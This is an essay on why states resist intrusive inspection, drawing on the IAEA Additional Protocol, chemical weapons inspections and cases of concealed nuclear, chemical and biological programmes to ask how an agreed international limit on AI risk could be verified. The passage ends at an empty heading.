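# Why States Resist Intrusive Inspection: the IAEA Additional Protocol, Chemical Weapons Inspections and Distrust over AI Limits

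## Why would an agreed AI risk level need inspection?

An agreed AI risk level is a limit, negotiated between states, on how much risk of catastrophe the development or use of advanced AI is allowed to create. No such limit is in force. If two rival states accepted one, each would have to decide whether to believe the other's reports that its AI work had stayed within the limit. A government that believed a false report would hold back its own developers (the companies and state bodies that build advanced AI models) while the rival's developers moved ahead. If it disbelieved a true report, it would probably leave an arrangement that was working.

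Governments have faced this decision over nuclear and chemical weapons for decades. Two international inspectorates, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), exist to help them make it. Most states have accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access, but a few with important nuclear programmes have not. No government appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection, the most intrusive tool in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

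With AI the temptation to cheat would be strong. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) notes that advanced AI is seen as a decisive strategic asset and an economic engine, and people dispute whether a country can hold back alone without endangering its security. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argue that states are much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify. Ideally, they say, a check would be very likely to catch a violation and would give warning before the violator gained any meaningful advantage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) defines verification more loosely, as any method that could make one party justifiably more confident that another is keeping the rules. That definition is closer to what inspectors have achieved in practice.

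### What the ceiling might measure

A literal ceiling on AI risk would be a probability. Two states might agree, for example, that neither will run AI projects with more than a one in ten thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Experts would have to estimate that chance using their judgement, because nobody can measure it directly. Two honest teams looking at the same model could easily differ by a factor of ten or more, so a rival would have no good way to tell an optimistic estimate from a dishonest one.

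A capability limit is more concrete because it names things that no model may be able to do, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* describes a future in which the leading AI powers agree on "red lines" of roughly this kind, modelled on earlier nuclear treaties. A tester can try to find out whether a model has crossed such a line, but only with access to the model.

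The easiest option to count is compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, which serves as a stand-in for risk. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. Wasil and colleagues consider agreements that would prohibit training runs above a set number of operations, or data centres above a set size. They put the training of the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Compute is a crude measure of danger, since a clever method can get a dangerous model out of a modest run and a huge run can produce something harmless. Its advantage is that chips and electricity leave traces.

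*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Only some specify a compute threshold, and one lists up to a hundred separate measures. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* starts from a draft agreement that would control chips and also restrict research, which is much harder to count than chips. So the field has not settled on what a ceiling would measure, and that choice determines what outside inspectors would have to examine.

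### Three ways of knowing

No matter what the ceiling measures, a government can learn about a rival's compliance from the rival's declaration, national technical means, and access to the rival's territory.

A declaration is a state's own report to an inspectorate of the materials, sites and activities that a treaty covers. It is easy to make and reveals only what the state chooses to include. The state also has the most to gain from lying in it. A declaration is still useful to a suspicious reader because it commits the state to specific statements that later evidence can contradict.

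National technical means are a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites, which need no access to the other side's territory. For AI, Wasil and colleagues extend the term to electricity data, customs records, large financial transactions and tips from insiders. Infrared cameras can detect the heat from a large data centre, and a reasonably accurate measurement of its energy use allows a rough estimate of how much computing it does. They also list ways to evade each method, such as putting the data centre underground, pumping its heat into a lake, or building it inside a power plant, where heavy energy use looks normal.

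North Korea gives an idea of how much outside monitoring can reveal. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, and the agency has since followed the country mainly through satellite imagery. According to *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, announced in November 2026 that North Korea had built an extension to its uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The report is less definite about what the country's plants are making, stating that North Korea "appears to continue" to produce the two materials that can be used to make the core of a bomb.

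Access means that inspectors go in, with the host's consent, to take measurements and samples, read records and talk to staff. They need not see everything. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, inspectors could tell one missile type from another with a neutron detector. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites this example to show that AI has no comparable instrument yet. Wasil and colleagues have a separate category for chips that automatically report their location or use. But for a host state worried about secrets, a reporting chip inside its own data centre is not so different from an inspector, so it is simplest to count both as access.

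### Correctness and completeness

Inspectorates call a declaration correct if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything the state had to declare.

Suppose a state declares ten data centres, and inspectors visit all ten and find the chips, power use and records just as described. The declaration is correct, but it may be incomplete, because the state could also have an undeclared data centre in a converted factory. Inspectors could not tell this from the ten visits, since a state without a secret site would submit the same declaration and pass the same checks. Returning to the ten sites every week would not help either, unless the records failed to balance, for instance because the state had imported more chips than the ten sites hold. To test completeness, inspectors need a clue from outside the declaration or the right to visit places the state did not list, and preferably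 both.

This gap also appears in a planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia, which has not signed the Additional Protocol. According to the same Reuters report, inspectors could enter any place on a covered site with as little as two hours' notice if they were already there, or 24 hours' notice otherwise. This is a strong check on correctness but does very little for completeness, because the short-notice visits cover only declared sites. Grossi called the terms "very satisfactory", though Reuters notes that he is running for UN secretary-general and needs at least Washington's acquiescence.

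### The two treaties and their inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all its nuclear material under IAEA inspection to verify that nobody diverts it from reactors and fuel plants to bombs. Kerr and Nikitin (2017), in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, a memorandum for the US Congress, explain that although these agreements formally cover all nuclear material in the country, in practice inspectors could visit and monitor only what the government had declared. This is how Iraq's annual inspections missed a large secret weapons programme before 1991.

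In response, IAEA members adopted the model text of the Additional Protocol in 1997, and each state decides whether to conclude one. With a Protocol in force, the agency can work towards the "broader conclusion", a finding that all nuclear material in a state, not only the declared part, remains in peaceful use. Reaching that finding takes time. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that 75 states had the broader conclusion, while the IAEA was still evaluating another 63 with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force.

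The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all chemical weapons for every member. States declare certain toxic chemicals and the plants that make or use them, and OPCW inspectors check that the declarations are complete and accurate. The OPCW describes these routine inspections as cooperative rather than investigative, so they are poorly suited to finding a plant that no one declared. To look for one, a member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. These inspections happen at short notice, and the inspected state may not refuse them.

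The inspectorates have little power to punish. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, explains that the IAEA does not itself discipline violators. The OPCW can remove a member, and it suspended Syria's privileges after finding the country in violation in 2021. For heavier penalties, both depend largely on member states and the UN Security Council, where Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures. Inspections do, however, give governments grounds to believe or doubt each other's claims. In a June 2026 statement on Iran, Grossi, the IAEA's head, told its board that agreements without verification by the agency "do not stand up to scrutiny" (IAEA, 2026). He has an institutional interest in that view, but it is hard to name a government that has been content with a rival's word on a matter this serious.

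### How many states said yes

Most states with safeguards agreements have accepted the Additional Protocol, though the refusals attract more attention. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025. Of these, 144, or about three in four, also had an Additional Protocol in force. Guinea and Somalia have since joined them, according to the European Union.

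However, that count gives Saint Vincent and the Grenadines the same weight as Japan, and the states that matter most for proliferation are not spread evenly. Saudi Arabia has not signed. Iran applied the Protocol under its 2015 nuclear deal with the major powers and stopped in 2021, as the deal unravelled. Algeria signed in 2018, but the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows that its Protocol had not entered into force by the end of 2024. Brazil objects on principle to making a voluntary instrument the standard for everyone. Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament project, compares this position with that of South Africa, which also regards the Protocol as voluntary but has concluded one and wants all states to follow. Together, the count and these cases suggest that most governments can accept intrusive inspection, and that the hard cases are among states with nuclear activities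 worth inspecting.

Routine chemical weapons inspections are common, but the published record shows no request for a challenge inspection. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the OPCW met its target of 200 industry inspections in 2024 and marked its 500th in China the same year. The OPCW also has the capacity to conduct a challenge inspection, at least on paper. Member states have a standing request that its staff stay ready for one, and in line with that request, *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) went to the organisation's executive council in July 2025.

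### Two objections that people run together

Governments that resist inspection, and commentators who doubt that AI limits could work, tend to give two reasons together: inspection would expose a country's secrets, and other countries will cheat. Both reasons reflect distrust of rivals, but the first calls for less intrusive inspection and the second for more.

A government worried about exposure is thinking of what the inspectors will carry home: the layout of a military base, the design of a chip, the methods of a leading company. It wants fewer visits, longer notice and more covered equipment. A government worried about cheating has its mind on the eleventh site. It wants more visits, shorter notice and the right to go anywhere. The same government can hold both worries at once, and would ideally like to inspect its rival thoroughly while admitting nobody. Under a treaty with equal rules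 that option is not available, since every right to walk into the rival's data centres is also a right for the rival to walk into one's own. (The NPT avoids part of this problem by being unequal. Its five nuclear-weapon states do not have to put all their nuclear material under inspection. Two AI powers bargaining over a common ceiling would be unlikely to accept an arrangement of that kind.)

The central difficulty is probably that the less two governments trust each other, the more access each needs before it can believe the other's declaration, and the less access each wants to grant. Wasil and colleagues list tension and distrust between states among the factors that affect how much intrusion a government will accept, along with how seriously it takes the risks of AI. A shared fear of AI itself might make both governments willing to accept more intrusion.

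It is also hard to tell from the outside which worry is behind a state's objection. An honest state with real secrets and a dishonest state with a hidden programme have the same reason to complain of espionage, so the complaint by itself is weak evidence of either. States' behaviour is somewhat more informative, but its meaning depends on who was deciding. A state that declines the Additional Protocol is refusing to be inspected, and fear of exposure is one of several possible explanations. When no state requests a challenge inspection, the potential accusers have held back, which is odd if fear of cheating is as strong as governments claim.

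## How far have governments' own declarations proved true?

States have good reason to fear cheating. Several governments have given inspectors declarations that left out entire weapons programmes, some of them for more than a decade. The known cases range from milligrams of enriched uranium in a laboratory to a weapons industry with tens of thousands of employees. The truth often came out through wars, defectors and changes of government, and less often through routine inspection than one would hope.

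### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and let inspectors into only some of the buildings at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre. It was secretly enriching uranium in other buildings there and at places elsewhere that were closed to inspectors. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, and highly enriched uranium can fuel a bomb. Hibbs (2012), in *The Unspectacular Future of the IAEA Additional Protocol*, reports that Iraq used three enrichment technologies and also experimented with reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel. The programme cost billions of dollars.

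Iraq's enrichment work ran from the early 1980s until the Gulf War of 1991. It came to light because Iraq lost the war and the UN Security Council then imposed inspections, giving inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. Even then, Iraq tried to hide the equipment. In June 1991, near Fallujah, inspectors photographed trucks driving off with parts of the huge machines used in one enrichment method, while Iraqi guards fired into the air.

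The IAEA found North Korea's plutonium declaration to be false in less than a year. North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in 1992, and the country told the agency that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Samples that inspectors took at the Yongbyon nuclear centre contradicted this. Reactor plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the ratio of the two shows when the plutonium was separated, and the ratios in the samples indicated several separations over a number of years. The United States then gave the agency reconnaissance photographs showing that North Korea had disguised some of the activity. According to Hibbs, staff at Yongbyon had put the radioactive waste in a hidden underground site.

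In February 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea for a special inspection, which a comprehensive safeguards agreement allows when the agency cannot do its job with the information and access it already has. North Korea refused, and the agency reported to its board that the country had broken its agreement. North Korea's declaration had helped the agency detect the violation because it included a figure that a laboratory could test. The agency proved within months that the declaration was false, but never established how much plutonium was missing from it. North Korea went on to test a nuclear bomb in 2006.

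### South Korea's small experiments

South Korea, an American ally with a large civil nuclear industry, had been under IAEA inspection since 1975. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes what it had failed to report. In 1981 scientists irradiated a small fuel assembly, containing about 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium, in a research reactor in Seoul. The following spring they dissolved it and tried to extract the plutonium. Yet South Korea's inventory report of 31 May 1982 listed the assembly as being in the reactor core, and in 1983 the country reported it as discarded fuel that had never been irradiated. That declaration was both incorrect and incomplete, even though the site was under inspection.

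In 2000 scientists at another site used lasers to enrich uranium. They started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal, from a stock that South Korea had also not declared, and produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The average enrichment was about 10 per cent, though some of it reached 77 per cent. The product contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the IAEA's yardstick for one bomb, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form.

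Both experiments came to light in 2004, within months of South Korea bringing its Additional Protocol into force, but the Protocol does not account for the whole discovery. In November 1997 the IAEA had already found two particles containing plutonium in samples from the Seoul site. Sampling of this kind was fairly new, so the agency treated the result with caution, and when it raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work. Further samples confirmed the finding in October 2003. South Korea admitted the plutonium experiment the following March, almost 22 years after it took place.

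The laser work is better evidence for the Protocol. The IAEA asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. Once the Protocol was in force, inspectors could visit, but South Korea would not let them take samples until it had submitted its first declaration. That declaration, in August 2004, disclosed the enrichment. Officials had to sign a broader statement knowing that sampling would follow, which probably pushed them to disclose the work. The declaration was still incomplete. The agency learned of some of the work on uranium metal only through its own checks, and it could not confirm how much metal South Korea had made because the laboratories had been gone for ten years.

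South Korea said that its government had not known about the laser experiments until June 2004. It said that only the head of the research institute had authorised them and that about 14 scientists took part. If so, the government had made false declarations without knowing it. The same could happen wherever a state based its AI declaration on reports from its developers. In a conclusion published by the IAEA (2004), the board's chairman called the failure to report a serious concern but noted that the quantities of nuclear material were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued.

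### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositary governments, along with the United States and Britain, yet at about the time it joined it was setting up a secret organisation called Biopreparat. Biopreparat officially made medicines and vaccines, but much of its work was on weapons, including anthrax and plague. The wider weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

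In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible, but the United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Outsiders had no right to visit, so the dispute remained unsettled until the 1990s, when a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson showed that the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

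Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which the treaty could not do. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. The British and American governments pressed Moscow in private, and in January 1991 their experts toured four of the sites, where their hosts continued to deny everything. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a second account. That year Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the programme had existed.

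Biopreparat had existed for about 16 years when Pasechnik defected. Its concealment is the largest deception of the group and probably the one that critics of self-reporting should cite first. It is less useful for judging how inspection performs, because there were no inspections. From 1987 members of the convention exchanged information about their laboratories, and the Soviet returns left out the weapons work, but no inspector was assigned to compare the returns with the buildings.

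### Syria's declaration of 2013

Until April 2013 Syria denied having any chemical weapons programme. After the sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, that August, and under threat of American air strikes, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and had 30 days to declare everything. According to Al-Bab (2025), a blog on Arab affairs, the original declaration listed 41 facilities at 23 sites. In 2014 an international mission removed the declared chemicals for destruction abroad, and the OPCW later verified that all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed.

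The OPCW's staff doubted from early on that Syria had declared everything. From 2014 a special team worked through the gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and a UN official told the UN Security Council that the Assad government had amended it 20 times. So many amendments, made while inspectors kept finding gaps, look more like a government admitting what it could no longer deny than a sign of good faith. The team had resolved only seven of the 26 issues it opened by the time Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024.

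The OPCW's director-general also made a simpler argument against Syria's declaration in his *Statement by the Director-General to the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the Executive Council* (2024). Investigators had attributed nine chemical attacks to the Syrian armed forces, and a state cannot use weapons it does not possess. He also recalled that the decisions of 2013 had given inspectors "immediate and unfettered access" to any place in Syria. On paper this was about as strong as access rights get, but the government kept out the team that identified those responsible for attacks, as well as one of the lead experts on the declaration. By 2022 the OPCW no longer had permanent staff in the country.

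Inspectors returned to Syria in March 2025 with the new government's help. Besides 26 declared locations, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others possibly linked to the chemical weapons programme. By January 2026 its teams had visited 19 locations, four declared and 15 suspected (UNODA, 2026). The OPCW's May report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), gives a total of more than 20. At least four of the locations visited appeared to be ones Syria should have declared. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. A team deployed in early May found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and equipment that still needed analysis.

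Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council in June that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* records the debate, in which Russia's delegate objected that the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and was rushing to assign blame, while Syria's representative expressed no such doubts. Syria's new government gains from blaming the old one, but it has also taken on the legal duties that follow from the find. In June it declared one more production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to Nakamitsu's next briefing in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

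In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction it had verified since 2014. The bombs were unfilled, according to ThePrint. So the confirmed finds are still modest beside a list of 100 suspect locations. Some of those locations may turn out to be innocent, and others may never be resolved. Israel bombed sites after Assad's fall, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo after Syria had reported the location to the OPCW. Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect ever to have a fully accurate declaration. The Assad government had also failed to report nuclear material, according to an IAEA finding mentioned in UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

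As with North Korea, inspectors learned fairly quickly that the declaration was incomplete, but finding out what was missing took more than 12 years and a new government.

### Honest reports and the cost of disbelief

Some states have corrected incomplete declarations themselves. Hibbs notes that Canada and Sweden, among others, disclosed old nuclear activities that they had not reported under their safeguards agreements, and worked closely with the IAEA to account for them. They did so because they expected the agency to apply the Additional Protocol rigorously. Their disclosures are therefore good evidence that the prospect of inspection improves declarations, but weaker evidence that governments report fully when they don't expect inspection.

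Romania falls between these states and Syria. Under Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator who fell in 1989, scientists secretly separated plutonium in a laboratory under IAEA safeguards when inspectors were away. The government that replaced his reported this to the agency in 1992 and invited it to investigate. New rulers have little reason to protect their predecessors' secrets and have often been the best source on them.

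Iraq after 1991 is an example of a largely true declaration that important governments did not believe. In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of its remaining chemical and biological weapons and kept poor records of doing so. Until 1995 it denied ever having had a biological weapons programme. By the time it was telling the truth about having no weapons left, it could not prove it, because it had lied so often and had destroyed much of the evidence that might have helped. Inspectors left in 1998, amid Iraqi complaints of spying, and did not return for four years.

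In December 2002 Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages stating that it had no banned weapons. The American and British governments rejected it, relying in part on an Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile biological weapons laboratories. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but such sources are not always right. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country, found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq's nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

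The earlier lies were a fair reason for suspicion. But an inspector may struggle to tell a false declaration from a truthful one with missing paperwork, and more searching does not necessarily help. Failing to find a weapon is some evidence that it is not there, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely inspectors were to find the weapon if it were there. A suspicious government will usually think that chance was low.

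### Why the cases give no rate of cheating

These cases cannot be used to estimate how often governments lie in their declarations. The only lies on record are those that were discovered, and a government that lied successfully looks the same from outside as one that told the truth.

The number of states caught hiding nuclear work does not show how many hid it unless we also know what share of them were caught. Hibbs names eight states whose undeclared nuclear work came to light: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Egypt, Iran, Libya, South Korea and Syria. At the time, 181 states had safeguards agreements. If outsiders caught every concealer, about 4 per cent of those states had concealed something. If they caught only one in four, there were 32 concealers, or about 18 per cent. Most of the 181 had little or no nuclear activity. If only 60 of them had anything worth hiding (the 60 is a guess), the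 two shares become 13 and 53 per cent.

Exposure is also not random. Iraq lost a war, Romania and Syria changed governments, a key Soviet scientist defected to the West, and the United States was photographing North Korea from above. A stable, closed state that has not lost a war and whose scientists do not defect is harder to catch. Any states that have escaped detection may therefore be quite unlike those that were caught. Countries already under suspicion also received much more scrutiny than the rest.

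States that report honestly are nearly as hard to count. The IAEA's broader conclusion comes closest to certifying honesty, but it rests on finding no sign of undeclared material. A simple tally would also give South Korea's case, which involved milligrams of material, the same weight as Iraq's, which involved billions of dollars, though a neighbouring state would worry more about Iraq's.

The figures for how long concealment lasted have a related flaw, because they include only concealments that have ended. The true average is probably longer. Iraq's enrichment stayed hidden for about nine years and the Soviet programme for about 16. Iran had gone 18 years without declaring some of its nuclear activities when the IAEA cited it in 2003, and South Korea's plutonium experiment took nearly 22 years to come out.

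## What does the Additional Protocol let inspectors do?

The Additional Protocol gives inspectors a way to enter undeclared buildings like those where Iraq enriched uranium. The IAEA's board approved the model text (INFCIRC/540) in May 1997. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the model's 18 articles. If a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement accepts a Protocol, it must accept every measure in the model. The Protocol prevails where it conflicts with the safeguards agreement.

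### What a state has to declare

A declaration under an ordinary safeguards agreement is mostly an inventory of nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Article 2 of the Protocol requires a state to also declare things it would need to make such material in secret. The state must provide a map of each nuclear site and describe every building on it, including the contents if they are not obvious from the building's use. It must report research on enrichment, reprocessing and reactors, even if the research uses no nuclear material. It must also list its uranium mines, its larger stocks of raw uranium, its nuclear plans for the next ten years, and any factories that make certain equipment, such as rotor tubes for centrifuges (the spinning machines that most countries use to enrich uranium).

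A state must submit its first declaration within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force. South Korea took about that long in 2004 before disclosing its laser experiments. After the first declaration, the state sends an update by 15 May each year and reports exports of listed nuclear equipment every quarter.

A state must report fuel-cycle research that it funds, authorises or controls. Its duty is weaker for private research, which it need only make "every reasonable effort" to report, and only if the work specifically concerns enrichment, reprocessing or the processing of certain wastes. The definition of fuel-cycle research excludes basic science.

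Another weakness is that the state draws the boundary of each nuclear site, so it could place a building it wants to hide just outside the line. The Protocol partly makes up for this by letting the agency ask about any nearby place it thinks might be connected to the work on the site, but again the state only has to make a reasonable effort to answer.

Most of these descriptions are general, and a dishonest government could write false ones. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), written when the US Senate was considering America's own Protocol, explains that they are still useful because the agency can check them against other information, including from other governments. If a state has described a building as a warehouse, for example, a satellite photograph of heavy power lines running into it would give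 the agency reason to question the description.

### Where inspectors may go

Complementary access is the agency's right to visit places that routine inspections don't cover. The kind of place determines what inspectors may do there and how strong a reason they need.

| Place | Reason the agency needs | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot let them in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any part of a nuclear site | None beyond checking that nothing is undeclared | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | No alternative |
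| Uranium mines, declared stocks of raw uranium, certain wastes | None beyond checking that nothing is undeclared | Look around, count and sample material, measure radiation, read records | No alternative |
| Dismantled nuclear facilities | Confirming that they are out of use | Same as on a nuclear site | No alternative |
| Declared laboratories and factories away from nuclear sites | A question or inconsistency in the declaration | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, read production and shipping records | The state must try to satisfy the agency by other means |
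| Any other location the agency names | A question or inconsistency in the declaration | Take environmental samples; look around and measure radiation only if the samples do not settle the question | The state must try to satisfy the agency at adjacent locations or by other means |

The agency normally has to give at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for a routine inspection and want to see another part of it, two hours is enough, and in exceptional circumstances they can give less. The notice must be in writing and state the reasons for the visit and what the inspectors will do. Visits take place during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. Officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them.

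Article 4 also bars the agency from checking the expanded declaration "mechanistically or systematically", so it cannot simply visit every laboratory listed. On nuclear sites it can choose places to inspect without any particular suspicion, which makes it hard for the state to predict where inspectors will go. Elsewhere it generally needs an inconsistency to justify a visit.

Oddly, the rules let inspectors do less on a first visit to a place the state has concealed than to one it has declared. At a declared centrifuge workshop, they can look at the machines and read the shipping records straight away, whereas at an undeclared one they start by taking samples.

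Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths or collect soil, water and vegetation, and laboratories test these samples for traces of nuclear material. Work with uranium or plutonium sheds microscopic particles that are very hard to clean up completely, and the mix of isotopes in a particle shows what kind of work produced it. In South Korea, two particles were enough to start the inquiry that uncovered the plutonium experiment. Article 9 also provides for sampling across a wide area to find unknown sites, but the agency's board must approve the method first.

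Some of the more useful provisions are administrative. The standard safeguards agreement requires a state to accept each inspector before the agency can appoint them, but under the Protocol an inspector counts as accepted if the state does not object within three months. The state must also issue inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Without them, an inspector's visa application would warn the state weeks before an inspection that is supposed to come with only 24 hours' notice.

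### What worried the negotiators

The IAEA's secretariat worked on proposals for several years after the Gulf War. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes how the secretariat sent a draft to the board in May 1996 and how a body called Committee 24 then negotiated the final text. By the time it sent the draft, the secretariat had dropped some ideas, including a proposal to verify certain imports. Under the final text, exporting states report shipments of listed equipment every quarter, while importing states only have to confirm a shipment when the agency asks.

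Much of the argument was about protecting legitimate industry. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee describes the result as a balance between strengthening safeguards and avoiding undue interference with lawful nuclear work. As part of that balance, the declarations are general, the agency may not check them systematically, and there are limits on what inspectors do at each kind of place. Article 15 also requires the agency to keep a strict system for protecting commercial and industrial secrets, including rules for its staff and procedures for dealing with leaks.

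Governments also had constitutional worries, because in many countries the state cannot simply order a private company to hand over information or open its doors. Rosenthal and colleagues treat this as one of the major issues of the negotiation, and it affected both what states must declare and where inspectors may go. It helps to explain why the Protocol requires less of governments when the research is private, and why a state that is "unable" to give access to some places may offer something else instead. A dishonest government could abuse that word, but it doesn't cover a state that is merely unwilling, and the state must still make every reasonable effort to answer the agency's question.

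The states without nuclear weapons also complained that inspection would burden their industries but not those of the nuclear-weapon states. This complaint dated back at least to 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson offered to put American civil nuclear plants under the same safeguards, partly to show that inspection would not put other countries at a commercial disadvantage through its costs or the loss of company secrets. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, that offer was critical in persuading countries such as Germany and Japan to accept the NPT. During the negotiation of the Protocol, many states again urged the United States to accept the new measures voluntarily, and it agreed to do so with exceptions for national security. The committee believed that a strong text had depended on this promise. It had reason to stress the point because it was recommending ratification,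 but the states' demand shows that they cared about fair treatment as well as secrecy.

### A workshop on an army base

An invented case shows how the provisions work together. On 10 January, a foreign company ships centrifuge parts to Norland, a country that has an Additional Protocol in force and has declared no enrichment work. The exporting country includes the shipment in its quarterly report, due by 30 May, and lists the destination as a metal workshop on a Norland army base. The IAEA immediately asks Norland to confirm the import, and Norland has 60 days to reply.

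If everyone uses all the time allowed, the reply arrives on 29 July, 200 days after the parts were shipped. The 24 hours' notice that worries governments can come after all of that. The agency could act sooner if it had other information, such as a tip from an intelligence service.

Norland replies that the parts never arrived and that the workshop repairs trucks. This contradicts the exporter's report, so the agency now has an inconsistency to resolve. Before requesting access, it normally has to give Norland a chance to explain. It may skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, for example by giving Norland time to strip out the workshop. Even then, it may not draw any conclusion until Norland has had a chance to explain.

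The explanation does not satisfy the agency, so it sends a written notice on Tuesday morning and its inspectors arrive on Wednesday. Because Norland has never identified the workshop in its declaration or confirmed the import, the inspectors may take only environmental samples at first. The army asks for managed access, which lets inspectors answer their question while the host shields unrelated secrets. It covers a row of armoured vehicles with tarpaulins and leads the team in by a side door. Norland may use such arrangements to protect any of the interests listed in Article 7, but they must not prevent the inspectors from establishing whether there is undeclared nuclear work in the building. It can therefore probably cover the vehicles, but not lock the inspectors out of half the workshop.

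The agency has to tell Norland within 60 days what it did there. The laboratory work may take longer, and the agency must report the results within 30 days of establishing them. If the samples are clean, that is reassuring but does not explain where the parts went, so the agency can ask to look around the workshop and measure radiation. Norland might then find papers showing that a dealer sent the parts on to a third country, and if that country confirms it, the question is closed.

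If the samples contain particles of enriched uranium, Norland has much more to explain. The particles could still have an innocent source, since second-hand equipment can carry them from its previous owner. The agency would want to know who that owner was and would compare the particles with samples from the owner's plant, if it could get them.

Norland could also refuse to let the inspectors in, but it would then have to help in some other way, perhaps by allowing samples from the ground just outside the base. If this did not answer the question either, the agency's director general could take the matter to the Board of Governors, a group of member states that oversees the agency. The Protocol contains no penalties of its own, so the board would rely on the older safeguards agreement and the agency's founding statute, which let it demand that Norland cooperate, find the country in breach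 of its obligations and report it to the UN Security Council. The agency could also request a special inspection, as it did in North Korea, though by then the dispute would be at least as much about politics as about the workshop.

### Is it "anytime, anywhere"?

Under the Additional Protocol, the agency can ask to visit any location in the country. Away from nuclear sites and the other places where it has automatic access, it needs a question or inconsistency to resolve first, and the state may be able to offer an alternative. Inspectors have to give written notice with reasons, and they normally come during working hours. These powers are narrower than the right to inspect "anytime, anywhere" that politicians and journalists sometimes describe.

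The Additional Protocol does not exempt military sites, so a state has no basis in the text for a blanket refusal on the ground that a site is military. The word "military" does not appear in any of the 18 articles. If a question leads to an army base, the agency can ask to take samples there, as it could at a civilian site.

Article 7 gives armed forces less explicit protection than it gives companies. It allows managed access for three purposes: to prevent the spread of information that could help others build nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, and to protect commercially sensitive information. Ordinary military secrets, such as the range of a new radar, are not on the list. A government could probably bring many of them under physical protection, and inspectors looking for uranium have little reason to insist on seeing a radar. A defence ministry might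 still want firmer protection, and the American defence ministry obtained it.

### What the nuclear-weapon states kept back

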